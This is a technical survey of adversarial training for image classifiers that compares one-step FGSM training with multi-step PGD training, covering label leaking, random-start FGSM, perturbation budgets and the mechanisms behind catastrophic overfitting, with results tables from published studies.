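A one-step attack makes a single forward-backward pass, and the loss fixes the logit direction for that pass. This direction is generally not the dominant left singular vector, so the backward pass doesn't return the dominant right one. Roth and colleagues argue that this is why one-step training does not protect sufficiently against iterated attacks.

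This explanation accounts for a persistent gap between the attacks, but the gap is often small in networks trained with one-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's network stayed robust to PGD for more than twenty epochs before it suddenly failed. If a single pass were always a poor approximation, the training should have been weak from the beginning. How much a second pass adds depends on the singular values and the probabilities, and both change during training.

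### Low rank within one image

Several papers describe adversarial perturbations as low-rank in a different sense. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 perturbation is a 32 × 32 matrix, which has at most 32 nonzero singular values. If only a few of them are large, the matrix is approximately low-rank. It can then be described well by adding a few patterns, each the product of a column profile and a row profile. For example, a pattern of horizontal stripes has rank one if it is constant along each row.

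Two perturbations can both have low rank as pictures and still not share a direction. A pattern of horizontal stripes and one of vertical stripes both have rank one, but they can be orthogonal as vectors. Conversely, adding the same random noise pattern to every image would put all the perturbations in a one-dimensional subspace, although the pattern would almost certainly have full rank. The Jacobian argument limits the dimension of the space that contains the gradients, but not the rank of a gradient arranged as a picture.

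In *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack*, Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco (2024) compared the singular values of 5,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet before and after PGD. The attack often changed only some of the singular values, so they infer that the perturbations are approximately low-rank. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison on 1,000 images, using PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that causes an error. About 70% of the relative changes in singular values were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Their networks included convolutional classifiers, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network, for which the changes clustered most tightly around zero.

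Unchanged singular values are only weak evidence that a perturbation has low rank. If we shift a picture down by one row and move the bottom row to the top, its singular values don't change, yet the difference between the two pictures can have rank 31. If we write a channel's perturbation in terms of the channel's own singular vectors, only 32 of the perturbation's 1,024 numbers affect the channel's singular values to first order. The histograms could therefore look the same for perturbations of high rank.

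A second experiment by Savostianova and colleagues is more convincing. They modified PGD to search only perturbations of a chosen rank, by writing each channel of the perturbation as a product of two thin matrices. At 10% of the maximum rank, which is rank 3 on CIFAR-10, this takes less than a fifth of the memory. The table gives the share of images whose predicted class was unchanged after ten steps. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet, and the rows for robust networks are averages over four networks.

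| Networks | 10% of maximum rank | 50% of maximum rank | Unrestricted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 83.0% | 80.3% | 79.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet, robust | 49.5% | 48.3% | 45.1% |

On the robust CIFAR-10 networks, perturbations of rank 3 changed about 17% of the predictions, and unrestricted ones changed about 21%. So effective low-rank perturbations exist, but this does not show that ordinary PGD produces them. As a baseline, Savostianova and colleagues also ran ordinary PGD, cut its final perturbation down to the chosen rank, and obtained essentially the same accuracies. Much of the effect of a PGD perturbation must therefore come from its few largest singular components.

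These attacks used an ℓ2 budget and stepped along the gradient. Most adversarial training uses ℓ∞ attacks, which step along the sign of the gradient. Taking signs can raise the rank of a matrix considerably, so the figures may not hold for ℓ∞ attacks.

### Directions common to many images

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a direction that works on many images. They took 64 ImageNet pictures, stacked the Jacobians of one hidden layer, and used a generalised power method to find the single perturbation that most changes that layer's output across the batch. They scaled it to 10 colour levels out of 255 and added it to all 50,000 validation images. With the most effective layer for each network, it changed the predicted class of 52% of the images on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50.

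This is strong evidence for a shared direction, because nearly all the test images weren't used to build it. Sixteen images were enough to reach 56% on VGG-19, and the perturbations also worked reasonably well on networks other than the one that produced them. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that the perturbations disrupt edge detection, which different networks learn in similar ways. But the experiment covers only ordinary networks, and it doesn't measure how much of an image's own PGD perturbation lies along the common direction.

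The shared subspace might also be a band of frequencies. The discrete cosine transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for gradual changes across the image and high frequencies for changes between neighbouring pixels. A frequency band is the same subspace for every image, so a defence could filter it out if the perturbations lay within it.

In *Toward Few-step Adversarial Training from a Frequency Perspective*, Wang, Cornelius and colleagues (2020) ran PGD on the frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and found that its perturbations contained both high and low frequencies. They concluded that removing either kind is not an effective defence. This is limited evidence about ordinary PGD, because their attack steps along the gradient without taking its sign.

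They also prove that their method doesn't need the frequencies at all. The transform is a rotation of the coordinates, possibly with a reflection, and can be written as an orthogonal matrix $C$. A gradient step on the frequencies, carried back to pixels, is

$$C^\top (C\, \nabla_x L) = \nabla_x L,$$

the same step as in pixel space. Taking signs breaks this equivalence, since a vector has different signs in different coordinate systems. Part of what an FGSM perturbation looks like therefore comes from the decision to limit each pixel separately and tells us nothing about the network.

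Taking the sign of the gradient made little difference to the attack's final success. Against the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy after twenty steps was 45.7% without the sign and 45.9% with it. After one step, the version without the sign was stronger, leaving 56.8% accuracy compared with 62.7% for a sign step of 8/255 from a random start. The version without the sign used a step size of 75 million, which presumably pushed almost every coordinate to the edge of the ball and so erased the starting noise. Its 56.8% is very close to the 56.1% that Mądry and colleagues report for plain FGSM.

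### An attack in a random subspace

PGD can still succeed when restricted to a random subspace, though one might expect it to fail if useful perturbations lay only in a few special directions. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* For each image, they chose a new random subspace, usually a random set of coordinates, and restricted the attack to changes within it. On 10,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, success dropped markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

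Success depended almost entirely on one combination of the budget and the share of available dimensions. For a subspace $V$ of the input space $X$,

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where $p$ names the norm. For an ℓ∞ budget $q$ is 1, so changing a tenth of the coordinates by up to 8/255 is about as effective as changing all of them by up to 0.8/255. For an ℓ2 budget $q$ is 2, and losing nine tenths of the dimensions is like cutting the budget to 32%. The same rule fitted a small network on MNIST and a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. The 10% threshold is therefore not a fixed property of networks, because with a larger budget an attacker can manage with fewer dimensions.

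Godfrey and colleagues derive the rule from a two-class linear classifier. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best perturbation changes the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the coordinates it may alter. A random tenth of the coordinates has, on average, a tenth of the total absolute weight.

This classifier has only one relevant direction, the weight vector, but attacks in random subspaces succeed because each subspace contains part of that vector. Their success is therefore compatible with a very small set of shared directions. Attacks along the special directions need a smaller budget than attacks along random ones. In a linear model with an ℓ2 budget, an attack restricted to nine random dimensions out of 3,072 would need about 18 times the budget of an unrestricted attack, while one restricted to the nine dimensions from the Jacobian would need no increase.

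### Variety among restarts

Mądry and colleagues found angles near 90° between perturbations from different restarts. This is the strongest evidence that even perturbations of a single image don't share a small subspace. Many vectors in $m$ dimensions must have an average squared cosine of at least about $1/m$, so in nine dimensions the typical cosine is at least about 0.33, an angle of roughly 70°. If the cosines are typically 0.1, the perturbations must span at least 100 dimensions. One fixed Jacobian doesn't explain most of that variation.

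But geometric variety can include noise left over from the random start, which changes the logits very little. To separate this noise from variety that affects the network's output, one could project PGD perturbations onto the row space of $J$ and test how well the projection and the remainder each fool the network. The amount of variety probably also depends on the network and the data, since Tashiro and colleagues found far more similar perturbations across restarts on a robust CIFAR-10 network, with a cosine similarity of up to about 0.78.

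Tashiro and colleagues' starting points give some indirect evidence on this. If $w$ holds their random weights for the logits, the input gradient of the weighted sum is $J^\top w$. Apart from the sign step, their attack therefore starts with a random direction in the row space of $J$ rather than the full input space. It found more adversarial examples than ordinary restarts did, so varying the start within those few directions exposed errors that noise in all 3,072 input dimensions missed.

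## Does training against one attack defend against the other?

Training a network against PGD usually makes it resist FGSM as well, but training it against FGSM makes it resist PGD only under certain conditions. Of these, the perturbation budget appears to matter most.

To see where the asymmetry comes from, write $L_F$ for the loss at an image's FGSM perturbation and $L_P$ for the loss at its PGD perturbation. PGD usually finds the higher loss, and wherever it does,

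$$L_F \le L_P.$$

Any reduction in $L_P$ then also lowers the upper bound on $L_F$. For example, if training brings $L_P$ below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, $L_F$ is also below 0.69, and the network classifies both perturbed images correctly, whatever the shape of the loss elsewhere in the ball.

The reverse bound has an extra term, $L_P \le L_F + 2\gamma$, where γ is the largest error of the linear approximation in the ε-ball. A low FGSM loss therefore limits the PGD loss only while the loss is nearly linear, and nothing in one-step training requires it to stay that way. Suppose that on the straight line from an image ($t = 0$) to its FGSM point ($t = 1$), the loss is

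$$0.2 + 9t(1 - t).$$

The loss rises steeply at the image, so FGSM moves the full distance, but it ends where the loss is back to 0.2. One-step training therefore has almost nothing left to correct on this image. Halfway along the line, though, the loss is 2.45, which is above $\log 10$, so a network with ten classes must misclassify the image there. An attack that follows the line in steps of a quarter of the budget reaches this point in two steps.

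### From PGD training to FGSM

The standard example is the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 with seven PGD steps at 8/255. Its accuracy was 50.0% against the PGD attack used in training and 56.1% against FGSM, which it had not been trained on.

High accuracy under FGSM can also result from misleading gradients, but a transfer test is evidence against that here. Mądry and colleagues trained a second copy of the network independently, computed perturbations on the copy and applied them to the original. If the original's gradients were misleading, these perturbations should have lowered its accuracy more than perturbations computed on the original itself. They lowered it less, to 67.0% for FGSM and 64.2% for seven-step PGD. Perturbations from a copy with ordinary training had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 85.6% for FGSM and 86.0% for PGD.

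Plain PGD training still gives robustness similar to what it gave in 2017. The ResNet-18 that Pan trained with PGD for a 2026 preprint scores about 44% under AutoAttack, the same as the larger 2017 network.

PGD training also needs a large enough network. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained this way predicted the same class for every image, although the same architecture could reach good accuracy with ordinary training.

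### PGD training with too few steps

The bound $L_F \le L_P$ assumes that PGD finds the higher loss, and PGD with too few steps may not. In *Towards Efficient Methods for Training Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Bhat, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a convolutional network on MNIST four times at a budget of ε = 0.3, using 1, 4, 8 and 128 attack steps. They then attacked each network with all four versions. Every attack began at a random point and used a step size of 2.5ε divided by the number of steps.

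Eight-step training was enough for the network to withstand even the 128-step attack. Its accuracy of about 90% matched that of the network trained with 128 steps. The usual MNIST recipe used 40 steps, so using eight made training about five times faster.

Training against a weak, four-step form of PGD failed to protect the network against the one-step attack. The network classified 99.98% of test images correctly under the four-step attack it was trained on, but its accuracy was lower under the one-step attack.

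Bhat and colleagues also computed perturbations on one network and applied them to another, each with the same number of steps as the perturbations used to train the attacked network. The table gives the resulting accuracies.

| Steps in training and attack | Perturbations from the same network | Perturbations from the other three networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.55% | 27.16% to 48.63% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 54.18% to 60.31% |
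| 8 | 93.88% | 94.26% to 97.27% |
| 128 | 91.70% | 93.92% to 96.69% |

When networks were trained with eight or more steps, their own gradients gave the most damaging perturbations, as they did for the CIFAR-10 network. When they were trained with one or four steps, perturbations from other networks were far more damaging, which is a sign of gradient masking. So one-step training only stopped an attacker from using this network's own gradient to find damaging one-step perturbations, and didn't protect it against one-step perturbations in general.

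### Label leaking

One-step training had already failed against iterated attacks on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on batches of 32 images, half of them with one-step perturbations. Their training attack moved each image towards the class that the network considered least likely. This training lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. At a budget of eight colour levels, accuracy under attack was:

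| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |

The network was almost as accurate against its own training attack as on clean images. It did slightly worse against the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random start, than a network with no adversarial training did. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated perturbations but saw no benefit, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

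When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM itself, the network was more accurate on FGSM images perturbed by eight levels (88.7%) than on clean images (76.6%). They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation depends on that label. They believe that a single step changes images in such a simple and predictable way that a network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation.

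They say an image's label has leaked if the network classifies the perturbed image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when the attack doesn't. The effect vanished with one-step attacks that do not use the true label. It also vanished with iterated attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied. The MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed earlier.

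Training with the network's predicted label instead of the true one removed most of the apparent benefit. After 90,000 training steps, accuracy under FGSM at eight levels was 85.3% with true labels, 40.9% with predicted labels and 37.9% without adversarial training.

Label leaking is impossible while the loss is nearly linear. FGSM raises the linearised loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, where $g$ is the input gradient, so if the real loss falls, the linear approximation must be wrong by more than that amount at the FGSM point. This agrees with Tramèr and colleagues' finding, on a similar network, that one-step training made the one-step attack a much poorer approximation of the iterated one.

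Mądry and colleagues found the same when they trained with FGSM on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The networks overfitted to the FGSM examples and had no robustness to PGD, which the researchers attributed to label leaking. They added that at smaller budgets the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable attack to train against.

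They also found that the FGSM-trained networks did poorly on clean images, but later experiments did not show this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and obtained 85.16% clean accuracy with FGSM training and 81.88% with ten-step PGD training, although the FGSM-trained network had lost all its robustness to PGD. A developer who monitors only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would therefore not notice that the training has failed.

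### A random start revives one-step training

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a small change could make one-step training work. The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which trains on the same batch several times in a row and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Each perturbation update is a single FGSM step, yet the resulting networks withstand PGD. Wong and colleagues noticed that free training never resets the perturbation to zero, and they guessed that this was why the networks were robust.

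Their version of one-step training draws a random point η from the ε-ball, takes one step of size α from there and clips the result:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x + \eta, y)),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big).$$

The test used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. All the networks in the table below used the same techniques to speed up training, and the attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

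| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 44%. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation worked almost as well (42.37%), even though that perturbation was computed for different images. The step size mattered just as much. Training failed completely with a step of 16/255, which is twice the budget and so moves every coordinate to the edge of the ball from any starting point. With a step of 10/255, about 37% of the coordinates end inside the ball.

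Tramèr and colleagues had tried a random start three years earlier, but their networks did not withstand full-strength PGD. According to Wong and colleagues, Tramèr's random start was more restricted, and each coordinate of the final perturbation was 0 or ±ε.

One-step training with a random start is competitive with PGD training but less effective. In Wong and colleagues' own experiments, one-step training reached 46.06% and PGD training reached 50.69%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar gap in the same set-up, with averages over five runs of 45.10% for one-step training and 50.04% for ten-step PGD training. Wong and colleagues write that one-step training is as effective as PGD training, which is true if one compares their one-step result with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published.

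Most of the reduction in training time came from changes other than the switch to a one-step attack. On the same graphics card, the original code of Mądry and colleagues needed about 83 hours for its full run. With a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls over a few epochs, seven-step PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, 284 times faster. Using one attack step instead of seven cut this to 6.3 minutes, a further factor of 2.8. An epoch took 25 seconds with one-step training and 105 with PGD training, close to the ratio of two gradient passes to eight, but one-step training needed 15 epochs to reach the target instead of 10.

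After label leaking, there was good reason to suspect that the new robustness was gradient masking again. Wong and colleagues therefore trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and computed their exact robust accuracy with mixed-integer linear programming, which determines whether any adversarial perturbation exists for each image. At a budget of 0.1, the exact accuracy was 96.8% for one-step training and 96.7% for PGD training, and no stronger attack can lower these figures. At 0.3 the exact computation took too long, but under PGD attack the networks scored 88.77% and 89.90%, respectively.

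Bhat and colleagues had found that one-step training failed on the same dataset at the same budget, even though they too used a random start. Their step-size rule gives a single step of 2.5ε, which always ends at the edge of the ball, whereas Wong and colleagues used 1.25ε. The networks also differed in size, so step size may not fully explain the difference, but the CIFAR-10 results also suggest that it matters.

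As a further check on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on their networks trained with a one-step attack from a random start. Average accuracy fell from 45.10% to 42.80%, which is a normal drop for networks with real robustness.

### The budget decides

The random start does not work at every budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at each budget from 1/255 to 16/255, and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, at each budget up to 12/255. They used five random seeds for each setting and attacked every network at its training budget with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts.

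At small budgets, up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN, all training methods performed almost equally well, including plain FGSM training without a random start. The 2γ bound would suggest this, since the linearisation error shrinks faster than the budget does.

Above those budgets, the methods failed one after another. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Adding a random start and using a step of 1.25ε extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. These failures are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network loses its robustness to PGD within about one epoch. The table gives accuracy under PGD at larger budgets.

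| Dataset and budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start | PGD, 2 steps | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% | 45.10% | 48.43% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.92% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% | 0.00% | 47.28% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 14.30% | 38.32% |

Two-step PGD training is nearly as good as ten-step training at 8/255 but unreliable at larger budgets. Its averages there, 9.92% and 14.30%, have standard deviations of 14 and 13 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. A second step therefore raises the budget at which training fails, but training can still fail above it. Larger budgets appear to require more steps, which may be why four steps were too few on MNIST at 0.3, almost ten times 8/255.

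Using a version of the network saved before the collapse recovers only part of the lost robustness. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% robust accuracy this way, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training under the same selection rule.

A perturbation budget that is safe on one dataset may not be safe on another. At 8/255, a random start kept one-step training from failing on CIFAR-10 but not on SVHN, with the same architecture. The SVHN networks that failed still had higher clean accuracy (95.38%) than PGD-trained ones (91.92%). These experiments used only convolutional image classifiers, and the safe budgets could be quite different for vision transformers or language models.

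A tested budget may not be entirely safe, even on the same dataset. Wang, Xu and Wang (2020) report in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* that one-step training with a random start was still quite likely to overfit in practice, though they do not say how often. The number of epochs and the learning-rate schedule also affect the risk, as Wong and colleagues themselves note.

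### ImageNet

Researchers usually use smaller budgets on ImageNet, where one-step training does well. Wong and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-50 in 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. At a budget of 2/255, the network's accuracy under PGD was 43.43%, compared with 43.28% for a network from free training, which took 52 hours (or 39 with the same half-precision arithmetic). At 4/255, the figures were 30.18% and 31.08%. The one-step network had lower accuracy on clean images, with 60.90% against 64.37% at the smaller budget and 55.45% against 60.42% at the larger.

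Andriushchenko and Flammarion repeated the experiment with and without the random start:

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

Plain FGSM training never collapsed, so the random start was unnecessary at these budgets. At 6/255 the random start seems to have done harm, because the network trained with it lost its robustness after about three epochs. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a random start had usually postponed failure to larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that repeating ImageNet runs with several random seeds takes a lot of computing, so the reversal may be due to chance in a single run. Neither group trained an ImageNet network with ordinary PGD, so their results don't show how far one-step training falls short of PGD training there.

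These successes contrast with the earlier failure of Kurakin and colleagues on the same dataset. Their network had 30.0% accuracy under the basic iterative method at a budget of two levels, while the ResNet-50 with FGSM training kept 42.1% under a much stronger attack. The training budget may explain part of the difference. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget for each image from a bell curve cut off at 16 levels. About 43% of those budgets were above six levels, the largest that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried on ImageNet. The two groups also used different architectures and training attacks, and half of the images in the earlier experiment were clean, so it is hard to say how much the budget contributed.

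## Why can one-step training fail suddenly?

Above a certain perturbation budget, networks trained with one-step attacks typically become robust at first, then lose that robustness through catastrophic overfitting. Pan counts a run as collapsed if accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in one epoch and then stays below 10% for three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

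### The course of a collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255, and it collapsed around epoch 23. Within one epoch, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, so the input gradient at an image was almost perpendicular to the gradient at a random point nearby.

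Other runs at the same budget failed around the same epoch. *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a run whose robustness peaked at epoch 15 and began to collapse near epoch 23. Pan's three runs, on a longer schedule, collapsed at epochs 19 to 21.

Measurements taken once per epoch can't show what happens first. Pan therefore repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, most of the robustness disappeared:

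| Measure | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD, 10 steps | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In a run checkpointed every 25 batches, the fall took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy probably rose because the training attack had stopped working. As Pan points out, the network was then training on effectively clean images, and ordinary training gives higher clean accuracy than adversarial training.

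The loss becomes less linear before robustness disappears. In Pan's finer measurements, the cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only afterward. In a run by Teymourian and colleagues, gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

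It is unclear how much warning this gives. In the run in the table, the cosine was still 0.82 at the last checkpoint before the failure, so nearly all of its decline happened within 100 batches. Pan also smoothed the curves that show the longer decline, and smoothing can make a sudden fall look more gradual.

Some images become vulnerable earlier than others. Pan followed 1,000 validation images and found that, of those the network initially classified robustly, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. The correct class tended to have a smaller lead on these images, with a median logit margin of 1.02, compared with 1.62 for the rest. Images became vulnerable in a similar order in a second, independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

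An experiment in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) fits this pattern. Huang, Fan and colleagues trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 images with either large or small input gradients. As they increased the attack's step size, training on the large-gradient images collapsed first. The two findings probably overlap, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so images with small margins tend to have larger gradients.

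### How the training attack stops working

One-step training can reduce its objective either by lowering the loss throughout the ε-ball or by curving the loss surface so that FGSM lands on a point where the loss is low.

Kim, Lee and Lee proposed in 2020 that a collapsed network has a distorted decision boundary. According to *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), they found that such a network appears robust to full-size perturbations but not to smaller ones.

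Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained at 8/255 by keeping the FGSM direction and varying the step size. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. When they stepped against the gradient's sign instead, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network does well at some perturbation sizes and badly at others.

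A full FGSM step therefore passes over a region of high loss where PGD's shorter steps can land. Huang, Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that large steps in one-step training with a random start may lower the loss only near the edge of the ball. They could trigger a collapse by increasing the step size to 14/255.

This distortion may also reinforce itself. Once FGSM perturbations start to lower the loss instead of raising it, training on them can strengthen the distortion that made the attack fail, so the next perturbations are even less useful. Teymourian and colleagues describe such a cycle, which would explain why the collapse is so fast. One-step training would also rarely recover without help because its batches no longer contain images from the region where the network fails.

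Wong and colleagues had instead suggested that FGSM training fails because its examples lack variety, and that a random start helps by adding examples from inside the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every ten-step PGD perturbation to a corner before training on it. The networks reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training and 0.00% after FGSM training. Training on corners alone is therefore sufficient, as long as the attack finds corners where the loss is high.

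### One filter that destroys local linearity

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network small enough to inspect. It had one convolutional layer with four filters, and they trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 10/255. Gradient alignment and accuracy under PGD dropped together, as in the ResNet-18.

After the collapse, one of the four filters was a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that compares each pixel with its neighbours. For the rest of training, this filter kept its direction, but its weights and the output weights attached to it grew much larger than those of the other filters.

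Edge detectors of this kind amplify noise. The simplest Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours, so it returns 0 where the brightness is constant. Uniform random noise of up to 10/255 per pixel typically changes that output by about 0.10, so the noise alone determines its sign. A filter that averages the same five pixels returns their brightness, say 0.5, and the noise changes it by only about 0.01.

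This sensitivity affects the input gradient, because it determines which ReLUs are on. On a clean image, the Laplace-like filter's output was mostly negative. Most of its units were therefore off and contributed nothing to the gradient. After Andriushchenko and Flammarion added random noise, nearly half of them were on. In a network with a single filter and output weights of equal size, the gradient alignment is

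$$\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{clean}}\; n_{\text{noisy}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{clean}}$ and $n_{\text{noisy}}$ are the numbers of image patches at which the filter's unit is on without and with noise, and $n_{\text{both}}$ is the number at which it is on in both cases. If 1% of the units are on for the clean image and 50% for the noisy one, the alignment is at most $\sqrt{0.01/0.5} \approx 0.14$.

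FGSM computes its direction at the clean image, where the gradient omits most of the units that a perturbation can switch on. PGD's gradient includes these units from the second step onward.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then set the filter to zero in the collapsed network. Gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse. This is direct evidence that the filter caused the loss of local linearity. The result doesn't explain why training produced such a filter, and a network with good alignment isn't necessarily robust.

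They could not identify filters with this role in deep networks, where the damage seems more spread out. Pan compared a ResNet-18's weights before and after a collapse and found that eight weight arrays, all in later layers, accounted for 58% of the squared change. But restoring the arrays that changed most to their earlier values raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network.

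Unusually large individual weights may still play a part. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found weights far from their layer's average in collapsed ResNet-18 networks. Penalizing these outliers prevented the collapse, but an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. The outliers resemble the oversized filter in the small network, although this doesn't show that they amplify noise.

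### Changes that accompany the collapse

Several proposed explanations are based on something that changes when the network collapses. Each change could be a cause of the collapse, a consequence of it, or another way of measuring it.

One such change is an increase in abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2024) reports that the number of these examples correlates closely with the collapse. FGSM can produce them only where the loss differs greatly from its linear approximation.

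In the run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked, the share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient alignment did, which suggests that the increase in these examples is a symptom of the distortion. They may still contribute to the collapse once they appear, and Lin, Yu and Liu found that penalizing them could prevent it. However, when Teymourian and colleagues used this penalty on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, they obtained only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for their own method.

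In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that the network forgets features that several classes share, such as wheels, which help identify both cars and trucks. For each class, they measured how much every feature in the last hidden layer contributed to that class's logit on adversarial images. They added up the positive cosine similarities between different classes' contributions. With ten classes, this score can be at most 90.

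The score was only 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting, compared with 25.6 in networks trained with PGD at 8/255, measured at the most robust checkpoint. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of the collapse, but their evidence is a correlation, since they did not test how removing or restoring these features affects robustness.

The low score may simply reflect the loss of robustness. Ordinary training also gives scores well below those of adversarially trained networks, and a collapsed network is effectively training on clean images. The score also doesn't track robust accuracy closely. By the end of PGD training, the score had fallen from 25.6 to 9.0, but robust accuracy had dropped only from 47.8% to 42.5%.

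Pan measured the training loss along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which remained robust, to the current weights, which had collapsed. The loss under the training attack stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, while accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its starting value. Pan infers that the training loss does almost nothing to keep the weights in the robust region, so they can drift out of it.

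A nearly constant training loss is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw, because the loss should fall noticeably if accuracy under the training attack doubles. Pan's use of label smoothing may explain part of the difference. With a smoothing value of 0.4, the usual definition sets the target probability of the correct class to 0.64 and divides the rest among the other classes. The loss then can't go below 1.44, and a model that predicts equal probabilities for all ten classes has a loss of 2.30. A 7.5% change from a loss of 1.9 is about a sixth of the range between these two values, which is small but not negligible.

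The drift also doesn't seem to be purely random. Resetting the weights to their running average prevents collapse in Pan's own training method but not in plain FGSM training. Pan concludes that the drift in plain FGSM training has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too. So the line between the two sets of weights shows that training can move from robust to collapsed weights without crossing a barrier, but it doesn't explain what causes that move.

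### Experiments that cause or prevent it

Experiments that change the data or the training can provide stronger evidence of a cause. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added a simple pattern to every image, determined by the image's class. If the pattern is strong enough, even a linear classifier can identify the class from it alone. One-step training collapsed at smaller budgets on the modified images than on the original ones.

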